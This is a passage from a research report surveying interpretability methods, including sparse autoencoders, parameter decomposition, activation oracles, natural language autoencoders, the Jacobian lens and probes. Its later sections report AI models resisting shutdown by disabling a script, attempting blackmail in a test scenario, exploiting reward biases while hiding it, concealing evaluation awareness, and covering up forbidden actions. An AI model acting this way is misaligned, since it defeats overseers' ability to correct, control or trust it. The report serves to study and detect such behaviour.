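A longer list usually allows fewer active features (a lower k) for the same accuracy, but identifying each one takes more bits. One published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, with 65 active per token. At 7 bits for each active feature's strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Doubling the list adds 1 bit per active feature, so it reduces the total only if the number of active features falls to 62 or fewer. Someone who cared only about having few active features would lengthen the list for any reduction in that number.

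They compared this with two extremes. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a list with a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but that seems to be a mistake, because their formula gives 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 2,006 bits, where 50,257 is the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The autoencoder's description is still the shortest, but by a much smaller margin. As they acknowledge, the comparison also unfairly favors the autoencoder, because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations while both extremes capture all of it.

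Their experiment on handwritten digits is fairer, since they compared only autoencoders with the same error. When the list of features was short, many had to be active at once, and they were small fragments or blurs. Long lists needed few active features, but these looked like whole digits copied from the training images. The description was shortest for lists of medium length, where the features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Most people would also describe a handwritten digit by its pen strokes, so the measure matched human judgement here. Nobody has shown that it matches human judgement for a language model's list of a million features.

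Minimising description length can also favour features that form a hierarchy. Suppose half the tokens in a wildlife book concern animals, and half of those concern birds. A standard autoencoder might learn one feature for birds and another for all other animals, each active a quarter of the time. Stating separately whether each is active takes 1.62 bits per token on average. Stating whether the token concerns an animal and, if it does, whether that animal is a bird takes 1.5 bits. Yet the hierarchy has more active features on average, 0.75 per token instead of 0.5, so training that simply penalises active features would discourage it.

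*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that description length gives a principled way to choose how many features to list, but leaves open whether those features are the ones that cause the model's behaviour. A short description of the activations could divide them into features other than the ones the model uses.

### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition deals with that worry by taking apart the weights, which do the computing, instead of the activations they produce. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), a paper from the company Goodfire, presents a version that works on a small language model.

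Each layer stores its weights in tables. The method writes each table W as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Part i measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction vᵢ, and adds that much of the direction uᵢ to the outgoing activations. For example, a table that doubles an applicant's debt and triples her late payments splits into a part that doubles the debt and a part that triples the late payments. If she has no late payments, the second part multiplies zero, so deleting it doesn't change the output for her.

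Training looks for parts with four properties:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. As few as possible are necessary for any one input.
3. The necessary parts give the right output whichever of the others are switched on, off or partly on.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

The third condition is the most demanding. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both might count as unnecessary under a weaker test. But deleting only one changes the score, so under the third condition both are necessary. Nobody can try every combination of parts, so training uses random combinations along with "adversarial" ones, which are found by searching for the combinations that do the most damage.

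The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 parts, and the method used about 10,000 of them. An average of 205 were necessary at each token. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, the method used about the same number. This is encouraging because lists of features tend to keep growing as researchers allow more of them.

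The parts do not yet reproduce the model very well. The original model has an average cross-entropy error of 2.71, and all the parts together have 2.72. Keeping only the parts with some estimated importance for each token raises the error to 2.94. The original's error was already lower than that after 12% of its training. In the adversarial test, predictions stayed fairly close to the original's after a 20-step search but bore no resemblance to them after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, so it is unclear how bad this is.

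The adversarial test was useful on the words "The princess lost". The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. In one analysis, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that could make this prediction with everything else switched off, and found six. These suggest a simple explanation, in which some parts carry the information that a princess is female forward to "lost", and others respond to the verb by making pronouns like "her" more likely. The six parts also work when "lady" replaces "princess", and they give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does.

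That last number is suspicious, because an explanation of a model shouldn't outperform the model. The six parts do so well because the search removed the parts that promote other words. When an adversary switched some of the removed parts back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that required the prediction to survive such interference kept 150 parts, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The short story does describe the two strongest pathways among the 150, but it leaves out most of what the model does to reach its answer. Any method that finds a small circuit by switching everything else off could mislead researchers in the same way.

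Another objection is that the method may miss the most important parts. It favours parts that are necessary for only a few inputs, whereas a circuit for something like avoiding detection might be running on nearly every token. The results partly answer this objection. Two of the parts the method found work together to direct attention to the preceding token, and they matter on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens. Removing one of them greatly reduced the model's attention to recent tokens, so the method can find parts that are almost always in use. It would probably have more trouble with several such circuits in one layer. If two circuits were always active together, it would have little basis for telling them apart.

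The number of parts is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to understand a whole model. If it grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 27 billion weights would have about four million parts. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for clustering parts into larger components, but they rarely used it because the individual parts were usually clear enough. Their way of taking a model apart is promising, but most of the compression is still to be done.

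## Fourth view: let a machine read the parts and report in plain language

A person would need most of a year to read a million feature labels, but a thousand copies of a language model, each reading at the same speed, would finish within an hour and a half. Some researchers conclude that a machine can read the list, or read the activations directly, and people can read what the machine writes, so the list doesn't have to be short enough for people to read.

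People could then start from their own questions. A loan officer who suspects that the bank's network relies on postcodes could ask whether it does, instead of searching a ranking for anything that looks like a postcode. Anthropic likewise complains that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". But the machine doing the reading is usually a neural network too, and nobody can follow its reasoning either. The officer would need some reason to believe its report if it wrote that postcodes played no part.

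### Automatic labels

The simplest job to give a machine is naming the parts. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. They used a loop of three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages of text, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description such as "fish".
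2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees only the description and some other passages, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The score measures how well the estimates correlate with the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and estimates unrelated to the activations score about 0.

Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "trout", and GPT-4 labels it "fish". On the words "The trout followed a salmon", the real activations are 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, while the activations predicted from the label are 0, 8, 0, 0, 8. The correlation is 0.61, a respectable score even though the label wrongly implies that the neuron responds to "salmon".

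Just over 1,000 of the neurons, about one in 300, got a label that scored 0.8 or more. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short label describes them poorly. Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders, in much the same way. These labels can still be too broad, such as "stop" for a feature that responds to "don't stop". Labels tend to do worse on tests of what a part does, like Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's removal of single weights, than on tests of when it is active.

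Labels based on activating texts also leave out how a feature affects what the model writes. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) describes each feature by both the inputs that activate it and the words it makes the model more likely to write, including its effects through later parts of the network. This should help with features like the "larger year" one in GPT-2, whose example texts were misleading about its effects. But even if every feature had a perfect label, the officer would have a million labels and still not have an answer to her question.

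### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by copying the model they want to study and training the copy to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the copy's second layer, they add an activation v from the original model to the copy's own activation h:

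h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The double bars mean length, so the formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in size, and without the rescaling some would overwhelm the rest of the prompt while others would have almost no effect.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about instructions the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training a model with 8 billion weights takes only about 10 hours on one high-end chip.

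The hardest tests involve information that isn't in the text. In one, the oracle has to find a secret word in models trained to hint at it without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, the model follows a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues needed only one question for each test, whereas the earlier methods needed a procedure tuned to each task. This is progress, but the oracle is still wrong about the secret word four times out of five, so its answers are guesses rather than reliable reports. It also wasn't trained to express doubt, so it often gives an answer when it has little evidence.

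Some right answers also show less about an oracle's ability to read activations than they seem to. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a paper from June 2026, warns that an oracle can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. If the text is a loan application with three late payments, the oracle could answer that the network refused the loan because of them. Anyone who read the application might guess the same, whatever the network had done.

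Karvonen and colleagues checked for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people, then giving the oracle the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle correctly answered about 14% of questions, such as what the person's favourite food was, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, so it must be using something beyond the text. But the models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The oracle therefore missed most of the facts the models had learned, perhaps because these activations didn't contain them in a usable form.

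An oracle's answers also depend on the question and on the oracle's training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then repeats the question with the options swapped, because an oracle may favour the option listed last. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trains otherwise identical oracles on activations from different models and reports that some fail to detect particular concepts. A "no" from an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using a concept.

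### Turning activations into text and back

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by describing an activation without being asked anything, and its training checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor sees only the text and produces an activation R(z). Training tries to minimise the average of

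‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 1.0, and rebuilding from the text gives 0.3, then the text accounts for 70% of the variation.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with small corrections that reduce the error. The verbaliser can't be trained this way because it produces words, and a word can't be changed slightly to see whether the error falls. Instead, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the smallest errors.

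This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early experiments the descriptions turned into gibberish while the error kept falling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both networks on summaries of texts, written by another Claude model that is told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about where the text stops. After this stage the descriptions account for 30–40% of the variation, and further training raises this to 60–80%. To test for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes hardly affected the reconstruction, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

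The method has helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. In one such case the user mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to explain the reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian well before that word and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers guessed that its training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses, and they later found such data. The case is a good argument for descriptions that need no question, because the researchers would probably not have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented this user as a Russian speaker.

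### The Jacobian lens

The verbaliser is a whole language model, and it can make things up. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from July 2026, uses a much simpler calculation but produces words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the lens to identify which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

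A language model turns its final activations into scores for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying them by a table of weights, W<sub>U</sub>. An older method, the logit lens, applies this table directly to activations from earlier layers. That works well near the end of the model, but earlier layers arrange their information differently. The Jacobian lens first translates. For each layer ℓ, it uses a table

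J<sub>ℓ</sub> = the average of ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>,

where h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the final activation at the same token or a later one. Each entry in the table is the amount by which one number in the final activation changes, on average, when one number in the earlier activation increases slightly. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. The scores for an activation h<sub>ℓ</sub> are then

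lens(h<sub>ℓ</sub>) = softmax(W<sub>U</sub> norm(J<sub>ℓ</sub>h<sub>ℓ</sub>)),

where norm rescales the activation as the model itself does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

For example, leaving out the rescaling, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (2, 0.5). This layer uses the first for "spider" and the second for "legs", but the final layer uses them the other way round. The logit lens would score "legs" at 2 and "spider" at 0.5, which is backwards. J<sub>ℓ</sub> swaps the two numbers, so the Jacobian lens gives "spider" the higher score. Something similar happens in a small Gemma model with 34 layers. When *J-Space* (2026) gives it the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens brings up "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens ranks "Spiders" first from layers 22 to 24.

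The result is another ranking, and because it covers the whole vocabulary, it is too long for anyone to read. But the first few words often make a decent description. When an outside program gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model ignored the results and did not mention this suspicion in its reply.

This ranking is easier to read than a ranking of features because its entries are already words and need no separate labels. It also describes one activation at a time, and averaging over many texts gives more weight to words the model is generally primed to produce than to effects specific to one prompt. Overlapping entries are less of a problem than in a ranking of attributions, because a reader can see that "fake", "fraud" and "false" near the top of the list express the same idea.

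The list doesn't show how its concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear whether a model is working out how many legs a spider has or checking a claim about it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the lens handles concepts without a one-token name poorly and that some readings make no sense to them. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise.

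### A small part of the activations

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector. Only a few of these vectors are strongly active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations formed by combining a small number of them. To count the active vectors, they rebuilt activations by adding one vector at a time until the next vector helped no more than a random direction would. They typically found about 25 in the middle layers. Together these vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions could explain.

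The J-space is a useful summary despite covering so little, because the part it covers has a large effect on the model's answers in certain tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the researchers replaced the model's "spider" vector with its "ant" vector, the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

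This could mean only that the J-lens vectors are one convenient way to reach information stored in many places. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found the direction for each unstated concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, although that part held only about 10–15% of the variation. Swapping the outside part worked 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

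They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the model was about to write, so that the test would measure lost reasoning and not just lost vocabulary. The model still wrote fluently, and it could answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive and find an answer in a passage about as well as before. When they suppressed the J-space across the widest range of layers, the model's accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, and it became worse than the unaltered Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

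So the lens shows a useful part of the model's processing, but an auditor can't assume that it shows everything important. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped its "Spanish" vector for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, a network that had learned to mark down certain postcodes automatically might do so without "postcode" appearing near the top of the lens's list.

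The top 25 vectors can also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the top 25 at any moment across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that many of the active words are facets of one object or scene. This helps explain why a short list can be readable even though no grammar connects its words.

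Outside tests have had mixed results. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in the same set of commentaries that his group replicated the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He expects the lens to be useful but limited, mainly for suggesting hypotheses. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he cautions that the J-space is at best an approximation to whatever working memory the model has. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found the Jacobian lens worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure. That test averaged over only 30 texts, and later 150, instead of 1,000, and GPT-2 is a tiny model, so the result is better evidence of how far the method extends than of whether it works in Claude.

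Two improvements followed. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network, to reduce the build-up of errors. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens of October 2026, which includes that change and deals with another source of noise. The original lens gives every position in its texts equal weight, even though some positions produce very noisy results. J++ sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary results, it showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

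### Invented content

The most serious objection to machine-written explanations is that they contain made-up claims, as the descriptions from natural language autoencoders do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check these descriptions against the text the original model had been reading. They found false claims at what they call a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about the records of a Korean dynasty, a description might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details.

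A verbaliser that gets details of the text wrong may also get details of the model's reasoning wrong, and those mistakes would be harder to notice. Anyone can check whether the text mentions a chronicle, but nobody can look up whether the model suspected that it was being tested. Oracles also invent details, and a question can make this worse by suggesting what to invent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. They found the oracles' inventions harder to recognise than the verbalisers', because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

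Rebuilding the activation tests a description as a whole much better than it tests each claim in it. A description that has nothing to do with the activation should lead to a bad reconstruction, but one with a few false claims may not. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. False claims also helped more when they were related to the text. That makes sense, because naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty can still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. Training rewards closeness to the original activation, so a description used in a loan office might say "bankruptcy" instead of "late payments" and still produce a close reconstruction.

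Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and give little weight to details that appear only once.

A stronger reply is to use the explanation to change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the verbaliser's descriptions did mention it. The researchers edited these descriptions to say that even numbers carried a penalty, rebuilt activations from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which numbers to write,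 so it must have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was brittle and didn't seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

The Jacobian lens has passed a similar test. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. While the model read the scenario, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The vectors therefore contributed to its good behaviour, but only a little, since the model still did not attempt blackmail in most of the altered runs.

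Researchers can also test these tools by building a model with a known secret and checking whether the tools find it. One such model had learned that the programs that score responses during training have known biases, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and had learned to exploit those biases without admitting it. The Jacobian lens regularly ranked "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even to unrelated questions, and never did so for an ordinary version. Automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder could also discover the secret without seeing the model's training data, which auditors with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably do. But the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never the reward programs, so an auditor using only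 that layer could have missed the motive. Planted secrets are also simpler than most of what a model learns in ordinary training, as Karvonen and colleagues point out about their own tests.

For beliefs that nobody planted, the best available check is whether the reports change when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated, using descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses showed such signs, and on seven of those ten the model never said it thought it was being evaluated. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic generally reduced the signs or left them unchanged. These comparisons show that the reports contain some real information, but not how often any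 one report is right. In the blackmail scenario, the method detected suspicion less often than the model stated it, apparently because the random tokens missed the short passage where it did so.

Asking the model whether it thought it was in a test would be easier, but the model might work this out only when asked, and a deceptive model could lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbaliser has less opportunity to do either, since it receives only a single activation and training rewards it for describing what is there. Their argument is plausible for lying but less convincing for working things out, since they concede that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains.

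Plain language doesn't remove the problem of length, either. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at one layer would produce about five million tokens, or several dozen novels. Auditors can sample a few positions and risk missing the important one, or have another language model search and summarise the descriptions. They would then be reading a summary of descriptions of activations, and either the descriptions or the summary could contain mistakes.

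## Fifth view: judge methods by use, not by human understanding

The first four views all aim to help a person understand something, whether a whole model, a rough version of it, a diagram of its parts or a written report. Three groups of researchers have dropped that requirement. Sceptics think no short explanation of a large model can be faithful, so they see little point in looking for one. Pragmatists judge a method by how well it does a job, such as catching dangerous requests, even if nobody understands the model better afterwards. Theorists want explanations that a computer can check and a person wouldn't need to read.

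### Sceptics: terabytes and paragraphs

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that an advanced model can be explained briefly enough for a person to keep the explanation in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is over a billion times smaller. They argue that if one existed, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

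You can always shorten an explanation by keeping only the main patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott object that this removes the edge cases, where the risks often are. A summary that correctly predicts 99% of a bank's decisions could still be wrong about everyone the network refused because of their postcode.

They also think the field has a poor record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's answer, but a 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one skill of a model with 70 billion weights, and those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". That was too harsh even in May 2025, two months after Anthropic had changed a model's answer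 from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by swapping one group of features for another. It is harder to defend now that descriptions of activations have helped researchers trace Claude's stray Russian replies to faulty training data.

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the search for detailed mechanisms, but they still want researchers to look inside the model and understand it at a higher level. Just as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, researchers would study patterns of activity across many neurons. They would then use those patterns to change how the model behaves.

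The argument from file size is weaker than it seems, because a short explanation of a model doesn't imply that a short program could replace it, particularly if much of the model's bulk is stored facts. A telephone directory of a million people might take up 30 megabytes, yet one sentence explains how it works: find the name and read the number beside it. Nobody could rebuild the directory from that sentence. The argument is stronger for judgements like the one in Hinton's pedestrian example, which may depend on thousands of small influences that no sentence covers.

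### Whether bigger models behave in more complicated ways

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that the problem gets worse over time. Early research on explanations found that too much information overwhelms people, so a useful explanation can contain only so much. Models can keep growing, so an explanation of a given kind has to leave out more and more. At two bytes per weight, a one-kilobyte explanation is about 3.4 million times smaller than Qwen3-1.7B and 54 million times smaller than Qwen3.5-27B. Pictures can convey more than text for the same effort, but Sarkar expects them to help only modestly.

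A model's behaviour doesn't always get more complicated as the number of weights rises, though this calculation assumes it does. The three-term loan rule subtracts 3 times the debt ratio. A programmer could replace that weight with 1,000 weights that each subtract 0.003 times the debt ratio. The rule would be hundreds of times longer, but every decision and its best explanation would stay the same.

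Real networks may have slack of this kind. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. Sarkar also allows that individual weights may be the wrong level to study, just as engineers can model a liquid's flow without tracking its particles. Gao and colleagues' sparse models are another counterexample, since enlarging them without adding non-zero weights made their circuits smaller and their predictions better. Cammarata now believes that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If so, neurons don't become harder to understand as models grow, although there are more of them.

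There is also evidence for the assumption. Describing a larger language model with the same error takes a longer list of features, and larger models can recall more facts and handle more languages. Sarkar is therefore probably right about a complete account of what a model can do. The argument is much weaker for an account of a single answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first identified the state as Texas and then answered Austin, and a model a hundred times larger might well use the same steps.

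Sarkar thinks losing the race would be less serious than it sounds, partly because people manage with short explanations of each other's behaviour, as Miller found. Sarkar also argues that most uses of AI are mundane, and that people can benefit from a model nobody can explain. But Sarkar accepts that explanations are essential where mistakes could do great harm, as in diagnosing disease, so this argument does little for the people who most need explanations.

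*the limited upside of interpretability* gives a sceptical argument that doesn't depend on size. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means they can't be predicted faster than by running them step by step. If an advanced AI interacting with the world is such a process, the best way to find out what it will do is usually to run it and watch. According to the essay, though, simplified models might still make reliable predictions of limited scope. Such predictions are enough for many purposes. For example, a regulator checking whether a bank's network ever penalises a postcode doesn't need a forecast of every decision.

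### Pragmatists: sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Pragmatists give a method a task and compare it with the alternatives, so they don't need to settle whether a short, faithful explanation exists. The best-known comparisons involve probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives a "yes" if the total is high enough. A person would learn almost nothing from reading its thousands of weights. A probe built on a sparse autoencoder uses the strengths of a few features instead, so a person can see what it relies on. Many researchers also expected it to be more reliable, because with fewer inputs it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

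In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model, using 4,046 prompts that included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

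The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used one feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 features handled new prompts of the familiar kind but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's approximation of the activations, which suggests that the approximation leaves out information the task requires.

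The features may still describe Gemma accurately despite this result. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the linear probe may be mixing many concepts correlated with it. Either way, the linear probe was the better choice for catching harmful requests.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They tested how much a researcher would gain from the option of using sparse-autoencoder probes alongside five standard methods. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on one set of examples, then scores it on a separate set. Using separate sets makes the comparison fair, because someone who tried many autoencoders and reported only the best final score would often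 find a winner by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option of these probes slightly lowered the average score. The option brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In two further comparisons, a single sparse-autoencoder probe had no advantage over an ordinary linear probe when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse on eight tasks whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

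One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in test sentences written in a different language from the training sentences. The probe's eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model use the features' labels to rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top one raised the score by 0.024, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Readable features make a probe easier to repair, but the repairs on these tasks are small.

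### Two laboratories change direction

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on today's models and which stand in for the problem they ultimately care about.

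They regret spending much of 2024 trying to improve sparse autoencoders by reducing the reconstruction error, the difference between the real activations and the autoencoder's approximation of them. An error of zero would be excellent but seems unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be before the features became useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the 113-task study, likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

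Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

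They also describe another case where looking inside the model was worthwhile. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

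One definition that fits this view counts a method as interpretability if it uses a model's internals and outperforms methods that examine only the model's behaviour. The linear probe for harmful requests would qualify if it caught more of them than a program that reads the conversation, even though no person can follow how the probe works. An attribution graph would not qualify until someone showed that it helped with a task. The definition is attractive because a computer can apply it, so AI systems could develop new methods by trial and error. That would be much harder if a person had to judge after every trial whether the model now made sense. But the definition doesn't require anyone to understand the model, so it describes a different goal from the one in this report's opening sentence.

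Whether a method passes also depends on the available alternatives. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They might therefore be the best available option for a new kind of harm that has no labelled examples yet, but would be of little use to someone who has thousands.

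Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. In the year before the announcement, the team moved towards research that should help with safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models are thinking at other levels of detail.

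Part of the reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to find the causes and explain them to the public.

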